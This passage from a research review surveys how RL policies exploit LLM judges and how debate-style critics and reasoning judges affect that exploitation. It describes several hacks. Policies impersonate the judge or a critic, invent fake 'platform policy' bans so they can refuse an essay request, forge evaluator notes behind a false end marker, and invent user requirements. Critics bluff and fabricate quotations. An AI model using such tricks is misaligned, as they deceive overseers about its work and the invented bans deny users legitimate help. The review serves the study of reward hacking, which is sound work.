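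Finally, comparing a response with a reference requires an answer that can be matched, and two good essays may have hardly a sentence in common. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer and harmed them on news summaries. Adding a correct summary to the judge's copy of the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. A judge that wrote its own summary first would probably have the same problem. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could instead commit to criteria or executable tests, but leaves this to future research, along with set-ups in which a second model points out errors to the judge.

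Few developers seem to use the remedy even where it would work. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, checked the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 configurations to which the rule could apply made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work the problem out step by step after showing it the candidate answer, the version Zhou found ineffective. All nine share a typing error, which shows that they derive from one prompt.

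### Full solutions and a one-word verdict

Zhou's policy had little room for working. Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool when it reads a proper solution. The policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first learned from 2,000 worked solutions and then wrote their own, up to 256 tokens long. A separate, fixed judge read the problem and the solution, without a reference answer, and could reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". GRPO trained the policies for 150 to 250 steps, each with eight problems and eight solutions per problem.

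Wang measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems using *greedy* decoding, which takes the policy's most probable token at every position. The table shows some of the results after 150 steps, with two control runs in which the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

| Source of the reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
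| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Gold labels | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.32 | – |
| Gold labels | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the largest average gain in accuracy at any checkpoint was 3.7 points, about one standard error at this sample size. Small real gains are possible, since one run gained 8.5 points. Under the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, and with the 1B OLMo judge the gap reached its ceiling of 98 points.

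The gold-label runs show how much the judge contributed to the poor results. In a re-test on 500 problems, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points from gold labels (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could improve this policy and the judges' rewards had failed to do so. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement under a judge may have had nothing to do with the judge. The falls in accuracy under weak judges can be attributed to the judges, because accuracy did not fall in the gold-label runs.

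Accuracy on the training samples alone would have overstated the policy's progress. Under the 3B Qwen judge, the share of the 1.5B policy's training samples that were correct rose from 51% to 74%. These samples are generated by choosing randomly among probable tokens, so they often miss an answer that greedy decoding would find. After 50 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, which is within the margin of error. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. This is useful to someone who samples from the model randomly, but it adds little to what the model can solve. The gold-label runs had the same early rise.

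The wrong sum of 5, 8 and 28 comes from one of these runs. The problem is to find how many pictures three people drew altogether, and the 1.5B policy got every step right except the last, where it wrote 31 instead of 41. Redoing that addition would have been enough to catch the error. The strongest judge had all the working in front of it, but the set-up gave it no space to redo the sum before replying, and it scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. Written working helps a judge only if the judge checks it, and otherwise just makes the solution look more plausible.

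Checking the arithmetic alone would not have been enough in most cases. Wang read 220 accepted answers that an automatic parser had marked wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. It was an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. A calculator would catch the slips, but a judge has to work out what the problem requires to catch a faulty plan. In nearly every set of runs, the wrong answers that the judges accepted were shorter than the ones they rejected, so padding does not explain the judges' mistakes. The policies also did not use the nonsense strings that can trigger some judges' approval. However, the smallest judge accepted 97% of wrong solutions that were cut off at the length limit.

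### Better judges accept fewer wrong answers

The quality of the judge made a large difference to how far the exploitation went. Wang measured quality before training by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The measure of exploitation is how much of the judge's remaining resistance the policy overcame:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

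where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate at the start. The 7B Qwen judge initially accepted 22% of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers and later 54%, so $h$ was about 0.41. Over the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the later level of $h$ was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Within each family, larger judges were harder to exploit. With the 0.5B policy, $h$ was 0.98 for the 1.5B Qwen judge, 0.82 for the 3B and 0.37 for the 7B. Size was a less reliable guide across families, since Llama and OLMo judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.67 and 0.85. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. That figure is slightly too high, because the automatic parser misread some correct solutions as wrong. In one sample of 50 answers that the 1.5B policy gave this judge and the parser marked wrong, 12 were right.

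Wang also gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge barely raised Llama's acceptance rate, and the others closed between 7% and 36% of the gap between its usual rate and accepting every wrong answer. Zhou found stronger transfer in at least one case, where a judge from another family went from accepting 76% of wrong answers to 92%, closing two thirds of the gap. How much a judge from a second family helps may therefore depend on which judge the policy trained against.

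One comparison by Wang counts against the idea that a judge's lead over the policy matters more than its absolute quality. The 3B judge has a larger lead over the 0.5B policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy, but the 0.5B policy passed the chosen exploitation threshold 3.5 times sooner. The 12 combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Wang also did not test a judge clearly weaker than its policy, since the only judge smaller than its policy solved almost as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%).

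## A weaker judge that reads the solution, with and without a critic

Most of the judges in the school mathematics experiments had little room to reason before giving a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let their judge reason step by step about each solution, but the policy still learned to exploit it. They then added a critic that argues against each solution before the judge votes. With the critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed near its peak as training continued.

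### The policy and its weaker judge

The policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the researchers set half of them aside for validation. When the judge solved the validation questions itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of the run. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of models to train the next.

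The policy reasoned privately and then wrote a visible solution. The judge read the question and the visible solution, without the hidden reasoning or an answer key, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct. A program also compared each final answer with a gold label, but these runs used the labels only to measure accuracy.

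### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To follow the judge's performance during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track correctness:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{right}}\, N_{\text{wrong}}\, N_{\text{accepted}}\, N_{\text{rejected}}}}.$$

$TP$ is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and $FN$ is the number of right answers that it rejects. $FP$ is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and $TN$ is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. Each $N$ is the total number of answers of the kind named. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The first two columns below use the hundred answers from the start of the report, half of which are right. The third column adds a judge that has become too harsh.

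| | Before training | More wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted ($TP$) | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Right but rejected ($FN$) | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong but accepted ($FP$) | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong and rejected ($TN$) | 35 | 15 | 45 |
| **MCC** | **0.61** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The coefficient falls by the same amount in both cases. This matters once training includes a critic, because a policy gains when the judge accepts wrong answers and a critic gains when the judge rejects right ones. The judge–truth gap would be 30 points in the second column and −30 in the third.

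Since the judge is frozen, a fall in MCC must come from a change in what it reads. Exploitation is the obvious cause, and Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking, their term for it, as a falling MCC. But the policy's accuracy also affects the coefficient. In the notation used earlier for accuracy $a$ and acceptance rate $p$,

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

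If the judge kept accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones while accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, MCC would fall only from 0.62 to 0.60. At 90% accuracy, it would be 0.49 even without exploitation. Accuracy stayed well below 90% in these experiments, so rising accuracy can't explain a large fall in MCC.

### Training against the judge alone

In the baseline runs, with no critic, the reward kept rising while MCC declined steadily. Accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy came to rely on authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and it sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also added commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary, and by 60%, almost all did. The policy's prompt may have led to this impersonation, since the published version mentions a judge and an opponent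 named Bob.

In one example problem, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile and that letter 9 would come next, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. It then wrote a series of approving remarks, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer.

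The policy's solution omitted the cases where letter 9 had already been typed or arrived after the secretary had typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is $\sum_k \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$. The judge's explanation repeated the policy's steps and its omission. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its instructions, which included a rule to ignore persuasive language, did not change.

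Unlike the invented quotations in the reading experiment, this exploitation would have been obvious to a developer who read a few of the solutions, even without gold labels. It is less certain how much the impersonation itself swayed the judge. It appeared in nearly every late solution, right or wrong, so its presence can't distinguish the answers that fooled the judge. Deleting the commentary and rerunning the judge would measure its effect.

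What the policy learned from the judge also carried over to new questions unusually well. When Kenton and colleagues trained on gold labels, reward was much higher on the training questions than on the validation questions, but when they trained with the judge, the gap was small. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap in both cases, but much more with gold labels. They suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain questions, while a judge's weaknesses are the same everywhere. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could teach a policy tricks that it uses on all the others.

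### Adding a critic

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to argue against each other before a judge. In the main version here, the debate has a single exchange.

| Step | Role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solver | The question | Hidden reasoning, then a visible solution |
| 2 | Critic | The question and the visible solution | Hidden reasoning, then a short critique |
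| 3 | Judge | The question, the visible solution and the critique | Eight votes on whether the final answer is correct |

The solver's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. One side's gain is therefore the other's loss, except for penalties for bad formatting and for critiques over a word limit.

The same model plays both solver and critic with different prompts, and each batch trains both roles, with roughly half going to each. To train the critic, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. The judge votes on each, and the update favours the critiques that reduce the solver's votes the most. To train the solver, the model writes several solutions to one question, each followed by one critique, and the update favours the solutions that keep the most votes.

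The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critics behaved the same way under both prompts and rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The judge therefore learns almost nothing from the mere fact that the critic objects. A specific objection can still help, because when a solution contains a real mistake, the critic can point to it and the judge can check.

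In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters at deployment, where there is no critic. They accept that the critic may lie in training, as long as the solver's answers become more correct.

### A higher peak that lasted

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy |
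|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Gold labels | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and gold labels: $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6) \approx 0.45$. That percentage is uncertain because the gold-label peak comes from a single run. It would be 37% if that peak were one point higher and 57% if it were one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

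How long the gain lasts matters more than its size, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when the baseline run has peaked and is likely to train past that point. With the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and MCC remained stable for much longer than in the baseline.

Slower learning might explain part of this. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so exploitation might only have been delayed. Two findings count against this. A slower baseline should reach roughly the same peak later, but the debate runs reached a higher one. The solver also seems to have stopped changing much. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that solvers improved for about the first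 40% of the run and critics for about the first quarter, with no clear trend afterwards. A long enough baseline run at the lower learning rate would settle the question.

By late in debate training, the solver had also stopped writing lines as if it were the judge or the critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

A transcript from a run with a 100-word limit shows how a critique can help. The problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The solver rewrote the problem in terms of a cubic equation that must have three positive roots, and found the lowest value of a quantity $E$ at which the cubic's *derivative* has real roots. It took this to be the lowest possible $E$ and got a minimum of about 15.86. The critic objected that at this value of $E$ the cubic has only one real root, so no three suitable numbers exist.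 The judge checked the claim, agreed and rejected the solution.

The true minimum is $22\sqrt{11} - 57$, or about 15.97, so the wrong answer was off by less than one percent and looked plausible. The judge tried several ways to find the minimum and failed, but it could still verify a single statement about a cubic. The commit-first remedy from the school mathematics experiments would have helped little here, because it depends on the judge solving the problem.

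In another transcript, the solver gave a correct and complete answer about logarithms in a geometric sequence, and the critic bluffed that it had misused the sequence's defining condition when a term is zero. The judge worked through the case and sided with the solver. Many of the critic's other objections were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won one or two votes out of eight but rarely a majority.

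Kenton and colleagues also gave the players bad instructions, telling the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, so even with a fallible judge, correct solutions were at first the easier way to win. This is a mild test because the policy had only been told to mislead and had not been trained to.

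### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared the solver alone, the solver with a critic, and a longer debate in which the solver also rebuts the critique. MCC held up best in the longer debate and worst with the solver alone, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal brought no advantage.

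The arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it had a rebuttal to read, and the solver's first answers were better. One transcript suggests how this works. The critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming an error, and the solver replied that the derivative was standard and showed why. A judge that can't check calculus needs that reply, whereas the normal judge could presumably have dismissed the critic's bluff without it.

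### Two solutions, or numbered steps

Giving the judge more material doesn't help by itself. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same question and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy exploited the judge faster than in a comparable baseline, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. They had expected a correct solution to expose the faults of an incorrect one. One weakness of the format is that a solution receives the full reward even when both are wrong. The two solutions also come from the same policy, and neither has to include a critique of the other.

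In the other attempt, the solver had to write numbered steps with a character limit on each, so the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect the formatting took up capacity the policy needed for the mathematics. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed a draw, or that used a fixed critic instead of a trained one, did no better than the judge alone.

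### When the critic exploits the judge

The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver must prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues now consider exploitation of the judge the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

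Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so word limits can keep the critic from describing them fully. The critic may also be better at evaluating solutions than at persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained it on gold labels with the solver frozen. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from its verdicts, or it may too rarely change its initial verdict.

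Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent, found the same problem. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The solver's accuracy improved more with a critic than without one, but the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional terms. In a version where the critic wrote twice, it would first agree with the solver, then argue against the solution in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

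Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the training algorithm compares answers to the same question. If a right answer keeps 10% of the votes and a wrong one 2%, the right answer still gets the higher reward. The judge can therefore become a poor classifier and still provide a usable, though noisy, reward. This fails if the remaining difference disappears, as may have happened in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

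Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The length of the critiques is at least as likely an explanation, since 768 tokens is several times the DeepMind limit and the DeepMind critic also dominated when it could write freely. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed for the runs they describe, so the difference between the two sets of results may change with other seeds.

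*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) calls preventing judge exploitation in debate an open challenge and proposes using several judges. In Zhou's experiments, a policy learned to satisfy a panel of three judges, which is a reason for caution about this proposal.

The choice of mathematics also limits the DeepMind result. A claim about the roots of a cubic is either true or false, and a weak judge can often check it. An essay or a research plan contains fewer such claims, so a persuasive critic might do more harm there. Even in mathematics, the judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer counted as a success.

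### When a critique helps a weak judge

A critique can help only if it contains something the judge didn't know and the judge uses it well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training. Stronger models solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models from the same families judged the solutions. The critic could agree or disagree with the solver. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the solver defended its answer to the judge.

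The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, lowering the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points while hardly changing how often it rejected right answers. Unlike the other two, these pairings had a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. In one of the failed pairings, between two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge started to summarise the critique instead.

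A rebuttal made no measurable difference, which agrees with the DeepMind finding for the normal judge. The critic's benefit did not come just from more text. On the programming problems, a second independent solver with its own defence did not make up for the missing critic.

Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weakens the claim that the successful judges were really checking. It adds mathematics, finds a benefit in five of eight pairings, and separates the cases by whether the critic was right. In one pairing that benefited, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, but they conclude that the judges were probably accepting the critic's view without checking it much of the time. That works well when the critic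 has no reason to mislead, but a critic rewarded for opposing every solution, as in the training experiments, could lead such judges to reject correct answers.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by applying best-of-N selection to both the solver and the critic. On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding one critique from an untrained critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and selecting the most damaging of many critiques brought no measurable further gain. A rebuttal helped on programming and logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

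Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after their runs with fixed critics failed, and they consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. Both findings could be correct. The Arcadia experiments chose among at most 20 solutions to each of 28 questions, and this kind of selection can't carry a trick from one question to the next. During a long training run, the solver can learn to reuse a trick across questions, as it did when impersonation spread to nearly every solution. If the critic never changes, the solver can keep learning what gets past it.

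## Judges that reason at length before they score

The judge in the DeepMind experiments reasoned before it voted, and the policy still learned to exploit it. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared judges that write out their own reasoning before they score with judges that don't. Both kinds of judge read the user's request and the policy's output. The policies were models that answer directly, so they had no hidden reasoning to show. Many of the requests were open-ended, such as writing an essay, and had no answer key.

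### A model in place of an answer key

The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues and treated a stronger model's scores as the ground truth. This "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters, published weights, and reasoning that anyone running it can read. It scored outputs from a public collection on a scale of 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train the other judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

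The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score without reasoning first. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, were first distilled from the gold judge, learning to reproduce its written reasoning and its score. They then trained with GRPO on the reward $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat s$ is their own. This second stage mostly fixed their formatting.

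Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO for up to about 1,200 steps, with eight outputs per request. During these runs, the training judge and the gold judge both scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

A model is a weaker standard than an answer key because a policy can persuade it. An answer key doesn't read the policy's arguments, whereas the text that fools the training judge may fool the gold judge too. If $v$ is an output's true quality on the same scale, the training judge's error is

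$$s_{\text{train}} - v = (s_{\text{train}} - s_{\text{gold}}) + (s_{\text{gold}} - v).$$

The experiment measures only the first difference on the right. That difference can shrink to zero while the second grows, if the training judge has learned the gold judge's mistakes along with its standards.

The gold judge had known weaknesses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that without web access it answered 17% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78% wrongly, so it is a poor check on facts. When a user message was meant to make it break an instruction in the system message, it still followed the instruction 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

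A judge that reasons at length can also choose the right response for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested models by having them choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 76.5% of the time, but in 38% of those cases its explanation missed the reason given in a reference explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the references and also graded the match, so part of that 38% may only reflect differences in how the two models explain a choice.

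### Scores with and without reasoning

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four weights, and none of them prevented the fall.

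When policies were trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from both the training judge and the gold judge rose. The gold judge's score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Someone who looked only at these two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved over-optimisation. A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak, and the gold score of its policies still declined after a higher peak.

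### The invented usage rules

The outputs told a different story. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama policy, after 1,100 steps against the 4B reasoning judge, refused on the ground that "platform policy" forbade it to write text of any kind. ("Policy" here means a provider's usage rules, not the model in training.)

After the refusal, the output continued with a line marking the end of the response and then what looked like an evaluator's notes. According to these notes, the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. The output then listed supposed rules against essays, personal development plans and texts of any specified word count, which covered exactly what the user had asked for. Many more lines repeated that the request was a violation and the refusal correct. Liu and colleagues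 inspected 100 outputs by hand and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

The gold judge gave the output 9 out of 9, even though a person could have rejected it just by noticing that it contained no essay. In its reasoning, the judge treated the invented rules as real: "The policy says that generating a 350-word essay is disallowed." It also concluded that the output contained no adversarial content, although its instructions were to look for such content and score it very low.

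The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. With a correction for style, it scored 89.6% in creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). Without the correction it scored 85.6%, still far above what one would expect from an 8-billion-parameter model. On the benchmark's harder requests, many of them about software or mathematics, it scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B. The policies built on Qwen models didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard, so the exploit's success depended on the starting model as well as the judge.

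### Why it fooled judges that didn't supply the reward

Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 supplied the reward that trained the policy. But the training judge had learned to reason by copying gpt-oss-120b, so a text that leads the training judge to a wrong conclusion has a good chance of leading gpt-oss-120b to the same one.

The content of the trick also suited this judge. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse requests that break its safety policies, and refusal is the right answer to such requests. The judge input didn't include the policy model's usage rules, so the judge couldn't check whether the ban existed. A refusal under a real ban and a refusal under an invented one can look identical to it, which is the problem of identical observations again. Hardly any provider would forbid a chatbot to write text, which was a good clue that the ban was invented, but the judge accepted the output's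 claim anyway.

The evaluation's format also made the exploit easier. The judge receives its instructions, the user's request and the policy's output as one stretch of text, so a false end marker can make the policy's self-praise look like a comment from whoever runs the evaluation. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early tests and had already put markers around the output. They later changed the prompt's format and structure and added rules aimed at this specific pattern, some of them in the system message, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

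The explanation is less certain for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, and the results on panels of judges suggested that such models tend to share errors. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. It is therefore an open question whether the exploit would fool a judge that came from another developer and had never learned from gpt-oss-120b.

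A second run shows in more detail how GPT-4.1 went wrong. The training judge, an 8B reasoning model, compared outputs in pairs within groups of eight, and each output's reward was the share of the other seven it beat. This took about six times as long as scoring outputs one at a time. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%.

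One of those requests was for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then restated the request with requirements the user had never given, including two specific headings and the word "done" at the end. It then supplied a version that met them all. GPT-4.1 treated the requirements as genuine and marked down the competing answer, from o3-mini, for not meeting them.

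Arena-Hard's instructions for these requests tell the judge to write its own answer before judging, much like the commit-first method from the school mathematics experiments. But GPT-4.1 could already see both candidate answers when it wrote its own, and it copied the policy's script with the invented headings. Both the script and the copy would crash because they call a `screenshot` function that MoviePy, the video library they use, doesn't have.

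### What the judges had to learn

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the reasoning judges effective. Before training any policies, they also measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
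|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 87.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Exploitation much as before |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Exploitation much as before |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Exploitation much as before |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Worse exploitation than at medium effort |
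| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High |

The judges without distillation reasoned, but they had learned only from the gold judge's scores. For each request, the gold judge wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Giving these rubrics to a non-reasoning judge supplied the gold judge's standards but not its way of applying them, and this was not enough. Effort refers to the length of the reasoning the judge learned to copy, which averaged 43 tokens at the low setting, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

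Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising its verdicts. The invented rules allow a less favorable reading. On this reading, a judge trained only on scores makes mistakes that the gold judge doesn't, so a policy that exploits them gets low scores from the gold judge. A judge also trained on the gold judge's reasoning shares more of its mistakes, and a policy that exploits those gets high scores from both. Distillation and longer reasoning would then have made the training judge better at steering the policy toward the gold judge's mistakes. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement at medium effort, or in the first 700 steps at high effort, came from better answers, because it measured improvement only by the gold judge's scores.

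In mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, a reasoning judge has failed outright. *ScalePRM* (December 2025) trained policies against a judge that checks solutions step by step in writing. In one of the resulting exploits, the policy appended a different problem to its output, and the judge evaluated that problem instead of the real one. The reward reached its maximum while test accuracy was near zero.

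Other results are more favourable. *RRC* (2026) reports that policies improve when a judge that writes out its evaluation gets more computation. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation. Training was stable with such a judge, as judged by steady reward growth and controlled variety in the outputs, whereas a reward model that only outputs a number led to severe exploitation. Steady growth is weak evidence by itself, since the reward also grew in the runs that ended in invented rules.

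### Choosing a judge by its benchmark score

The fixed test would have been a bad way to choose among these judges. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the non-reasoning judge of the same size, yet the policies trained against them scored at opposite extremes of the gold judge's scale. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it.

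A fixed test covers outputs that existed before training, but a policy in training moves towards outputs the test doesn't contain. This may be why *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, is a good guide for best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, but a less reliable one for PPO. *RewardBench 2* describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that benchmarks count every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few even help. Scores that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

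Lai and colleagues compared two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same 8B policy separately with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average performance improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. That average included mathematics and programming, so the evidence doesn't depend only on scores from a model.

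On the first benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example of an unsound reason, a judge correctly chooses a comforting reply to an upset user, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that verdict may learn to write bullet points.

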